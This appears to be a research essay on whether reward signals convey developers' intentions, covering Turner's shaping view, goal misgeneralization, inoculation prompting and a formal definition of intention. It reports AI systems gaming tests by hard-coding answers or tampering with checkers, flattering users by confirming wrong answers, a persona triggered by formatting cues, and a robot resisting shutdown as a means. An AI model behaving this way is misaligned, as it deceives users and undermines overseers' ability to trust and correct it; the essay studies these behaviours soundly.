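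*Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Rewarding the agent for reaching the coin had selected both for going to the coin and for going right, because the two had always coincided in training.

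*Utility ≠ Reward* also argues that the reward function can't be the policy's objective because the policy has no direct access to it when it acts. But an agent can pursue something it has no direct access to. A novelist can aim for posthumous fame, which she will never observe, if she has some idea of what would bring it about. A policy could likewise aim for high scores if it had learned what they depend on, though it would be guided by its picture of the grader, which might be wrong. So the argument doesn't rule out a policy that pursues reward, but it does show that the policy would need some internal basis for doing so.

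### Pizza, trash and the reward button

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, developed the shaping view more fully in 2022. He argued that trained policies generally do not optimize for reward, and that developers should think of reward as a tool for building habits of thought in the policy rather than a description of what is good.

In one of his examples, you go out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thoughts that it will be fun to see your friends and that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out your wallet. None of them is about reward. Reward strengthens what your brain was doing beforehand, so if you had instead been thinking how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger, and you would have become a little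 more like someone who cares about reward for its own sake.

Turner's other main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that were active, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Turner calls the button a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward". Later the robot works out what the button does and could press it itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but nothing in its history has made it seek such changes. If it cares about getting trash into cans, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that spends its time pressing buttons won't clear up any trash.

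This last step assumes a robot that already has a goal and can foresee how training would change it. If a robot has only habits, its values don't protect it in this way, but it doesn't want reward either.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward, because the definition concerns only its behavior and choices. People may partly meet it too, since Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. He accepts that intelligent agents will probably come to value reward to some extent, but he does not expect it to be their main motive.

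An obvious objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that want high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, including through relatives) but did not produce creatures that care mainly about their fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal.

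The comparison with evolution shows that the inference is invalid, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the conclusion will be false. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive, whereas a system trained on text about machine learning may well have a concept of reward.

Ordinary engineering supports his other claim, that reward does not express how good an outcome is. Developers often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. They might give a robot points for getting closer to a door when they only care about it going through. If we read the reward function as a list of what they value, we get their values wrong. On Turner's account, they are choosing a schedule of reinforcement and should judge it by the policy it produces. The textbook view can also accommodate reward shaping, but only by treating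 the extra points as an exception to the rule that reward should state the task.

### Two meanings of reward hacking

When language models began cheating on coding tests, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two things. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest value. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. The coding assistant that stored the five delivery charges was gaming a specification, because it found a bad way to pass the tests but did not change the scoring.

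He separated three claims that readers had tended to run together:

- It is not true by definition that reward is what a trained system optimizes for.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal.

Only the last claim is a forecast, and he has set out conditions that would prove it wrong. A trained policy that optimized for reward would refute the forecast but would not affect the claim about definitions. A record of cheated tests does not refute the forecast, because a policy can cheat from habit or because it takes passing the tests to be the task.

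The line between the two kinds of hacking is not sharp. One reader mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like reward optimization, because the AI tampered with the measurement. But another reader counted the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera, in which case the AI had only given the reward function false evidence. How we classify the case depends on where we think the reward function begins.

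Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that reward could become a policy's main goal only if the policy had thoughts about reward early in training, while its main motive was still forming. A robot learning from scratch would have no such thoughts. He now says he had not appreciated that language models already have the concept of reward from pretraining, where they also see many descriptions of machines that cheat to get it. A model might pick up the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward and then act it out. Turner also expects that developers could easily get a model to try to maximize its reward by instructing it to.

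This is a substantial concession, because the pizza example implies that reward strengthens thoughts about reward if they are present, and in a language model they can be. Turner still expects ordinary training not to produce a reward optimizer, but the update rule alone no longer gives much reason to expect this. Whether it does depends on what models are thinking when they earn their scores, and their written reasoning is an uncertain guide to that, as he points out. A model that writes "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well", may be repeating something from its training text, or may be describing a means to some other end. Only sometimes would the phrase express a wish for reward itself.

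### Policies that do track reward

Turner limited his 2022 argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thinks this leaves out the systems that matter, including people and language models. His main counterexample is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It combines a network that estimates who is winning with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. Gwern argues that with enough search it reaches finished games, where actual wins and losses replace the estimates, so the network only saves time, as a cache does. He notes that programs of this type will give up territory or pieces when ahead if that makes the win safer, because the reward counts only wins, not the margin.

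Turner answers that most of AlphaZero's skill comes from its learned estimates, not from searching on the reward, so it may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in the past. Gwern seems right that search can correct many false proxies. For example, a program that gives up pieces to secure a win is not just collecting pieces. But the reward in these games is for winning, so we cannot tell from the program's behaviour whether it aims at winning or at the reward for winning. AlphaZero also plans with an internal version of the game, so a false entry on an external scoreboard wouldn't change its moves.

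Gwern also has an objection that applies to policy-gradient training itself. Suppose a simple network chooses between two levers and learns to pull the left one because only that lever gives a reward. If the developers stop training and move the reward to the right lever, the network goes on pulling left, as Turner would expect. Now suppose they train a network that has a memory and sees its recent rewards, and they move the reward between the levers from time to time during training. If they move the reward again after training ends, this network will pull the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switch to the other. Its parameters are fixed by then, but it has learned to use recent rewards as evidence of which lever gives a reward.

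So a crude learning rule can produce a policy that adapts to reward, and we can't infer from the rule what the policy does. This doesn't make the network a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the game's only task is to earn reward, so the network never has to choose between the two. It does undermine the idea that a policy never sees anything like its reward. A chatbot usually gets no score before it finishes its answer, but a coding assistant that runs the tests and reads the failures sees something very close to its score and can revise the program it is writing in response.

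Part of the dispute comes from the word "agent", which can mean the learning algorithm or the policy it produces. One reply to Turner compared his complaint about reinforcement learning researchers to telling biologists that evolution doesn't favour genetic fitness because people don't care about it. The learning algorithm can optimize for reward whether or not the policy does. Another commenter warned against confusing a policy that is optimized for reward with one that is optimal for it. Seizing the reward button might be the best way to get reward, but training improves a policy step by step and may never come near that behaviour. Turner accepted that he had read *Reward is enough* too harshly, since its thesis doesn't require policies to have reward as their goal.

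A better argument for expecting reward-seeking comes from the variety of training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training favours whatever patterns lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. It considers a coding agent that earns points for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Three kinds of policy could do equally well:

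- a policy that seeks reward;
- a policy with some unrelated long-term aim, which performs well in training so that the developers will deploy it;
- a patchwork of narrower motives, each of which works in its own kind of case.

A policy that pursues only what the developers intend may receive less reward than all of these, for example when correct code fails a faulty test.

Several arguments suggest that training could produce reward-seeking rather than a patchwork. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward is a simple goal and that pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning about means. *Physics of RL* adds a formal model of how training on diverse tasks could favour general patterns, if what a policy learns from one task carries over to others. Turner himself remarked in 2022 that if a policy were trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen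 its reward-related thinking, while only one would strengthen each specialized skill.

This challenges his point about the things that accompany reward. Redness can accompany reward in one set of mazes, but it won't also accompany reward in sonnets, coding and arithmetic. The more varied the tasks, the fewer things accompany reward in all of them, and the grader's approval is one of the few that remain. But developers may use only a handful of graders, in which case a separate motive or habit for each would be enough to earn reward. Training also stops well short of the best possible score. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models never learn certain ways of gaming their rewards because they never try them during training. I expect the breadth of training to affect the outcome more than anything in the update formula.

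### Breeders, teachers and what they meant

Another reply to Turner is that reinforcement learning researchers certainly pursue reward. They design methods to produce policies that score highly. Programming an Atari player by hand would often be easier, but they want methods that work across many games without too much computing power. Reward is therefore largely a means even for them. A company training a chatbot, for example, uses ratings to get a product that people find useful.

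The comparison with evolution fails here because evolution has no intentions. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers are more like dog breeders, because they choose both the conditions and the standard of selection. A breeder may want dogs that bring sheep down from a hill. Her aim explains why her collies circle and crouch, but the collies need not share it, and they may do the same to ducks or to children in a garden. We would have to study the collies to find out whether they want to keep the group together or just respond to things that run.

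Developers test a model before releasing it, just as breeders also look at the puppies before deciding which to keep. *The behavioral selection model* treats this testing as a further round of selection, which can work against the reward. If the developers reject a version that flatters people, their intention affects the result even though their raters rewarded the flattery. If they see the flattery and release the model anyway, that decision, like the reward function, is evidence of what they were willing to accept.

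Unlike a collie, a language model can represent what its developers want. *Selective breeding* mentions documents such as Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its model to have. The developer is therefore more like a teacher than a breeder, since pupils know what their teacher hopes they will learn. Some come to care about the subject and some about the marks, while others only acquire the habit of doing their homework. The essay accepts that a model can likewise understand its developers' intentions without adopting them. On the shaping view, then, the developers' aims may be present in the policy, but claiming that they are there and affect what the policy does requires evidence.

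The policy might also have almost no aims. *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close every opened bracket, and it does not claim that anything inside the system resembles a belief or a wish. A collection of such tendencies could produce fluent, well-adapted behaviour without any overall goal.

Training could have produced the café reply in two ways. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes one, in which raters reward answers they would have marked down if they had known more, and training makes such answers more common. The chatbot then praises the woman's plan because praise earned high scores before, and it need not have any view about what she or a rater will think. In the other, training produces a policy with an internal goal close to winning approval, and the policy praises her plan because doing so serves that goal. In both cases,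 the developers may have sincerely wanted honest advice, and the raters may have given the same scores.

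## How much of a developer's intention a reward signal can carry

Two policies that would answer every training question the same way get the same reward under any reward function, however differently they would behave elsewhere. This limits what developers can convey through rewards, even when they know exactly what they want.

### When truth and agreement score alike

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that gives true answers. She can't check every answer, so she has users judge them. In each of 100 training questions, a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The chatbot earns a point if the user approves of its reply, and these users approve of replies that agree with them.

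If the users are right all 100 times, any given reply gets the same score from a reward for truth as from a reward for agreement. A reply that agrees with the user is true and earns a point under both rewards, while a reply that disagrees is false and earns nothing. Since the update rule uses only the scores, training the same starting model with the same random choices would produce the same weights under either reward.

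If the users are right only 90 times out of 100, a policy that always tells the truth earns 90 points from them, and a policy that always agrees earns 100. On the other ten questions, training makes the policy more likely to agree with the users' mistakes, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

She might hope that some mistaken users learn the truth before they rate the reply. Let $q$ be the fraction of the ten who do, and suppose that these users approve only of a reply that corrects them. The truthful policy then earns $90 + 10q$ and the agreeable one $100 - 10q$. They tie when $q$ is one half, and the agreeable policy earns more when $q is lower. Asking 10,000 questions of the same kind instead of 100 wouldn't help, because both totals would grow in proportion.

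When the users are always right, the scores can't distinguish agreeing with them from telling the truth. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on questions about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the correct answer. The model learned to imitate replies that praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked it out. As a side effect, it also learned to confirm wrong answers. The model was trained on fixed examples rather than rewards, but the examples had the same ambiguity.

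*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the task with three larger models. After training, a Qwen model confirmed about 30% of users' wrong answers and an OLMo model about 15%, while a Gemma model did not become sycophantic. The training task didn't determine how to respond to a mistaken user, and the result depended on which model was trained.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories run the version in which users are always right. One wants a truthful chatbot, while the other wants one that agrees with customers because it thinks this will bring them back. They use the same starting model, questions, users and random numbers. The scores and the weights of the finished policies are therefore identical, even though the laboratories had different intentions.

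Lang, Pope and Grietzer discuss a similar case in an online dialogue. An agent earns reward for winning a board game, but it can win only by being friendly, because the other players won't cooperate with unfriendly agents. Pope points out that rewarding it for "winning and being nice" would not change any of the scores. He concludes that the label people put on a reward function doesn't matter, because only the scores affect the agent.

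If selection history fixes a policy's function, the two chatbots have the same function. That function is hard to identify because every reply that earned a point was both true and agreeable. Philosophers of biology have long argued about a similar problem with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of these were flies, so selection alone may not show whether the snapping is for catching flies or anything small, dark and moving.

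If the designer's intention determines a chatbot's function, the first laboratory's chatbot is for telling the truth and malfunctions when it confirms a user's mistake, while the second laboratory's chatbot is working properly when it gives the same reply.

Both chatbots assign the same probabilities to the same replies given any prompt, so the difference in what the laboratories wanted doesn't explain anything the chatbots do. Someone who knew the starting model, the questions and the scores could not predict the replies any better by learning what either laboratory wanted. The difference does help explain what the laboratories do next. If a tester finds that the chatbot accepts 17 × 6 = 112, the first laboratory has a reason to retrain it and the second has a reason to leave it alone. The difference also affects what we can blame each laboratory for.

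In practice, laboratories with opposite intentions would rarely train in exactly the same way. A laboratory that wanted a truthful model would probably include some mistaken users in training, tell its raters to check facts, and test for flattery before release. A company's intentions are therefore useful evidence about the policy it trains, but they affect that policy only if they change the training or the testing.

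Training can encourage a behavior that the reward function doesn't specify. Pope argues that no sharp line separates a reward function from the environment around it. If other players refuse to cooperate with unfriendly agents, their refusal encourages friendliness as a bonus for friendliness would. Grietzer answers that engineers still need the distinction when they want to vary one and hold the other fixed. Both can be right, so someone who reads only the reward function may miss much of what training encouraged.

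### Why reward functions are poor records of intention

The developer in the example had one simple aim. A developer's aims are harder to infer from a real reward function because it usually rewards things that nobody wants for their own sake.

People's choices mix ends with means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it might do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

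The paper makes this precise. Let $r$ be the reward that expresses Alice's ends, and let $V_*$ be the value of each state, which also counts the reward the state leads to later. A learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and zero point,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. When $\beta$ is small, the learned reward is close to what Alice wants and gives only a little credit to means.

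Rewarding a state even slightly for leading to a goal can do great harm. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent starts in a common state, passes through an intermediate state where it loses a point, reaches a valuable goal and returns to the start. If the goal is worth 20 points and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. If the designers instead give the intermediate state 1 point because it leads to the goal, a full round appears to earn 21 points, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1 point per step. An agent that maximizes this reward never leaves the intermediate state, and by the true reward it loses a point at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of conflation has this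 effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

Marklund and colleagues also show how the error can arise when developers learn a reward from human comparisons. The standard method assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward each contains, but people also consider what each will lead to. If they compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so every means is rewarded as an end. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for most real settings, but the underlying problem is familiar. A rater might approve of encouraging the woman with the café because confidence will help her negotiate a lower rent. The score doesn't include that reason, so training may reinforce encouragement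 where it helps nobody.

Designers also add hints when they shape rewards. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota. The designers wanted the agents to win, but most of the reward function covered several other things that they thought led to winning. When they tried rewarding only wins and penalizing only losses, training was about ten times slower.

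Hints in a reward function can reverse the designer's preferences. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reviews 19 papers on self-driving cars, 13 of which used such hints. Suppose a car gets a point for each stretch of progress and loses a point for a crash. A car that drives four stretches and then crashes earns 3 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Knox and his colleagues could make this comparison for nine published reward functions, and seven of them scored crashing halfway through a drive higher than staying parked, though the designers would presumably have preferred the parked car.

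Finally, designers edit rewards until the behaviour looks right. Sony's researchers first rewarded their agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress around the track. According to Mathewson, it learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk passing, so they added a reward for passing. Knox found that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, as had all eight driving teams that described their process to him.

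This practice partly supports the purpose view, since the designers' intentions do influence the policy. They watch what it does, compare that with what they wanted, and adjust the reward function. But the final reward function reflects the corrections that one learning system needed. Knox reports that a reward function that works best with one training set-up can do worse than other reward functions with a different set-up. Designers can also correct only what they see, so if they never watch the car approach a level crossing, their edits won't convey what they want it to do there.

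### A correct reward and the wrong aim

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, as intended, but it learned the wrong aim and kept running to the right after the coin had moved. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some, so a count of collected coins can mislead. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

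The original study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, after which the agent could find it anywhere in the level.

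By analogy, even a few questions from mistaken users could be enough for a developer who wants true answers to teach her chatbot to put truth before agreement, provided that the chatbot is rewarded for correcting those users. If the users reward agreement instead, the chatbot will learn the opposite from the same questions. To convey her intention, the developer needs cases that distinguish it from other possible goals, and those cases must be scored correctly.

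In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent seemed to learn to pursue a means as an end. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, but earned nothing for collecting keys, so the reward itself did not mix ends and means. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

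In a third experiment, the designers' intention was itself incomplete. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted both colour and shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designers cared about.

### The same answers under a different instruction

Language models allow a further test, because developers can reinforce the same answers while changing the instructions that come before them. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. Most of these experiments fine-tune the model to imitate a fixed set of answers. They are therefore weaker evidence about reward than experiments that score the model's answers would be, though both methods make chosen answers more likely.

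Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three times on the same correct answers to short maths questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they instead told it that it always used capitals, it later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

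Wichers and colleagues did the same for test-gaming. They trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a stored value and failed two hidden tests. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model wrote fewer of them later. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the base model, even though every training example gamed the test. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write proper Python without learning to return stored answers by default.

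In more recent work by Africa and Holmes, a Qwen model hard-coded answers to 96% of new problems after ordinary fine-tuning on a similar task. Inoculation reduced this to 5%, but that version of the method also added correct examples, so the drop can't be attributed to the instruction alone. When a user typed the training instruction back in, the rate rose to 76%.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models have to make an arithmetic expression from given numbers but can also tamper with the file that checks it. During training with rewards and an added instruction that pointed to this loophole, two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. They almost never did so when tested without the instruction.

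Developers have used inoculation in training major models. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with rewards on coding tasks and told them that reward hacking was allowed. The researchers were worried about *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction greatly reduced this effect. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

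A likely explanation is that the update rule trains the policy on an answer given in a particular situation, which includes the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that were better at producing the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the cases where they could measure it.

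Africa and Holmes cite a rival explanation from Riché and Warncke (2026), who attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed instruction that is later removed. But the instruction's content also matters, since unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, worked much worse. In the maths task, telling the model to behave as if the user's answer was correct made it less likely to accept wrong answers later. Telling it to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly didn't reduce its acceptance of wrong answers. Wording also matters in ways that are harder to explain. "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well than the same sentence with "Behave" instead of "Respond".

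For the purpose view, these results mean that the reinforced behaviour doesn't determine what a policy learns from it. Two developers could reward the same program for passing the same test, and one could get a policy that games tests by default while the other gets one that does so mainly on request.

### Right answers, wrong reasoning

Changing the instruction can also make a policy worse. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. They told it to do this if necessary and said it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It wrote special cases in 28% of its answers.

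The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded the special-cased ones and kept 146 honest solutions, many of which they checked by hand. They then deleted the instruction and trained the model to imitate these solutions and the preceding reasoning. On new problems of the same kind, the model wrote special cases significantly more often than before training. When they kept the instruction in the training data, it wrote them less often than before training.

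The model's reasoning may explain this result. Half of the samples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. The model produced the final code the researchers wanted, but it was also learning to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

Alex Turner, who supervised the work, counts this as a success for the shaping view, because training strengthened the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer. One reader replied that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but need not strengthen whatever computation inside the model originally produced the answer. The gradient favours any change that makes the same words more likely. The researchers also did not train a model on the code alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

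The effect also depends on the starting model. The same data raised the rate in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already wrote special cases often. In every model, though, the rate was higher when the instruction was deleted than when it was kept. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today. But they approved only honest code and still strengthened a bad habit found in the reasoning, which undermines the common assumption that a developer who approves only good results will get a policy with good habits.

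### What instructions leave behind

Dubiński and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour returns both when somebody asks for it and in response to sentences that merely resemble the inoculation instruction. If the model understood the instruction as a person would, the behaviour should return only when somebody asks for it.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 innocuous-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting request. When later questions included that request, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, four of the ten never gave the name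 and three gave it at most 1% of the time. When tested with the original instruction, the models gave the name close to 100% of the time. The rate was also substantial after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied greatly between models.

The last result shows that a model can link its behaviour to the form of a sentence instead of its meaning. A different inoculation instruction gave cleaner results, so this failure isn't inevitable. It also seems weaker in conditions closer to reward training, where models learn from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for them, and then tested it on other subjects. When given the exact training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had learned from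 its own false answers and about 22% if it had learned from another model's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment after similar sentences or sentences with the opposite meaning.

Africa and Holmes tried to stop the English instruction from triggering the unwanted behaviour by replacing it with a new token (a unit of text) that ordinary users cannot type. They taught the model what the token meant, used it during training and deleted it before release. When given the old English instruction, Qwen models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after ordinary inoculation and 0.1% after the new method. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of removing it, and it failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. A policy may therefore have learned an unwanted behaviour even when the wording used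 in training keeps that behaviour out of ordinary use.

### Documents and written principles

Developers can tell a model what they want through instructions in a prompt. They can also train it on documents about themselves and their aims, or on written principles and the reasons for them.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests how earlier documents could change the effect of later training, although it used artificial associations, not descriptions of a company. They first taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations could then inoculate the model, but had no such effect before the model learned the associations. Since the words "You are Alice" don't mention capitals, the effect depended on what the model had already learned about Alice. Documents about a developer might work in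 a similar way, so that a model that had learned that its developer values correction would learn something different from an ambiguous set of scores than a model that had not.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is among the most prominent sets of written principles. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions have to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. The new version rests on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style advice and added guidance on how conversations, memories and other context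 should inform a model's view of what people want.

Explaining the reason for a rule can help in cases the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the developer writes "Correct users' mistakes" and explains that people act on the answers they get. The rule covers wrong arithmetic, and the explanation also covers a woman who is about to spend her savings on a café plan that her own figures don't support, even though her question contains no factual mistake. A score of 1 or 0 contains neither the rule nor the explanation.

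Writing a principle down doesn't put it into the policy. Developers can place it in the prompt, train the model to predict or discuss the text, or ask graders to score answers by it. If they use it only to instruct graders, it reaches the policy only as scores, with all their limits. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully meet the updated Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them absorb the principles.

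Examples in such a document can also be ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This is the same problem as with the 100 correct users. If honesty, kindness and caution all lead to the same reply, the example can't show which should take priority when they conflict.

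### Reward in context

Defenders of the purpose view can accept most of this and reply that instructions, documents and principles set the context in which a policy learns what reward is for. A pupil praised in drama class for playing a convincing liar doesn't normally conclude that her teacher wants her to lie, because she knows that she is acting. The same praise for a real lie would teach her something else. By this reasoning, an inoculated model was selected for gaming tests when told to, so its function is to do that rather than to game tests in general.

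*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends a similar idea by labelling the kind of evaluation behind the feedback, rather than preventing flawed feedback from affecting later behaviour. With these labels, a model can learn how flawed feedback relates to the behaviour the developers want under better oversight. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

The reply works well against the claim that inoculation separates a policy from its selection history, because the instructions were part of that history. But anyone who makes it has to give up the idea that the *reward function* fixes what a policy is for. The same reward function can produce different policies when the instructions differ, so a defender has to appeal to the starting model, questions, instructions and scores together. That is close to what proponents of the shaping view recommend studying. The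 main remaining disagreement is whether to call the result of this training the policy's purpose.

The drama pupil also understands what her teacher is doing. A model that returns to an unwanted persona after being told not to adopt one has learned something cruder, at least in that case. Even a clear explanation from the developer doesn't establish that the model has taken the reward in the intended sense.

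For the developer who wants true answers, the value of written guidance depends on her scores. If her users are always right, a document explaining why mistakes need correcting might lead the policy to favour truth over agreement, since none of the scores conflict with it. If ten users are mistaken and reward agreement, an instruction to correct them will conflict with the scores, and training may teach the policy to ignore it. Inoculation is a counterintuitive alternative, in which she tells the model during training to treat every user as correct and drops the instruction afterwards. When Africa and Holmes tried a version of this on the maths task, again with some correct examples added, the Qwen model's rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 30% to 18%, while the OLMo model's stayed at 15%.

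## When a trained policy counts as intending something

Two laboratories that want opposite things can train identical chatbots, so we can't infer from a developer's wishes what a finished policy aims at, or whether it aims at anything. We need a criterion of intention that applies to the policy itself. Researchers have proposed one, but philosophers disagree about whether language models can intend anything, and some legal scholars think courts should proceed without settling the question.

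### Intentions as reasons for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intentions by its reasons. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

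In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 50 to Bob and the garage 20, and he would give up 5 to spare the car. Burning the garage is then worth 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50 and he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the payout. If a falling tree were going to crush the car anyway, doing nothing would be worth −5 and he would still burn the garage, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

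The definition thus separates means from side effects, as the doctrine of double effect does, and it counts means as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off before it has finished. If someone guaranteed the beans, the robot could skip that step, so it intends to get the beans even though it has no other use for them. Similarly, a coding assistant could intend to pass a test only as a means to something else.

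Formally, Ward and colleagues compare the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows with an alternative $\hat\pi$. Leaving out some details about chance, the agent intends the outcome $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative with $Y$ held at the value it would have had under $\pi$. The inequality holds for Bob's payout (25 ≤ 50) but not for the car (25 ≤ −5).

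$Y$ can also be a set of outcomes, because people often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to get a tax deduction. The gift costs her 5 and each benefit is worth 4, so she gains 7. If she could have one benefit without giving, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would still give. With any two, keeping it would be worth 8, so she wouldn't. Ward and colleagues therefore accept a set of outcomes if the inequality holds for it and for no smaller set within it. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because the newsletter belongs to no such set.

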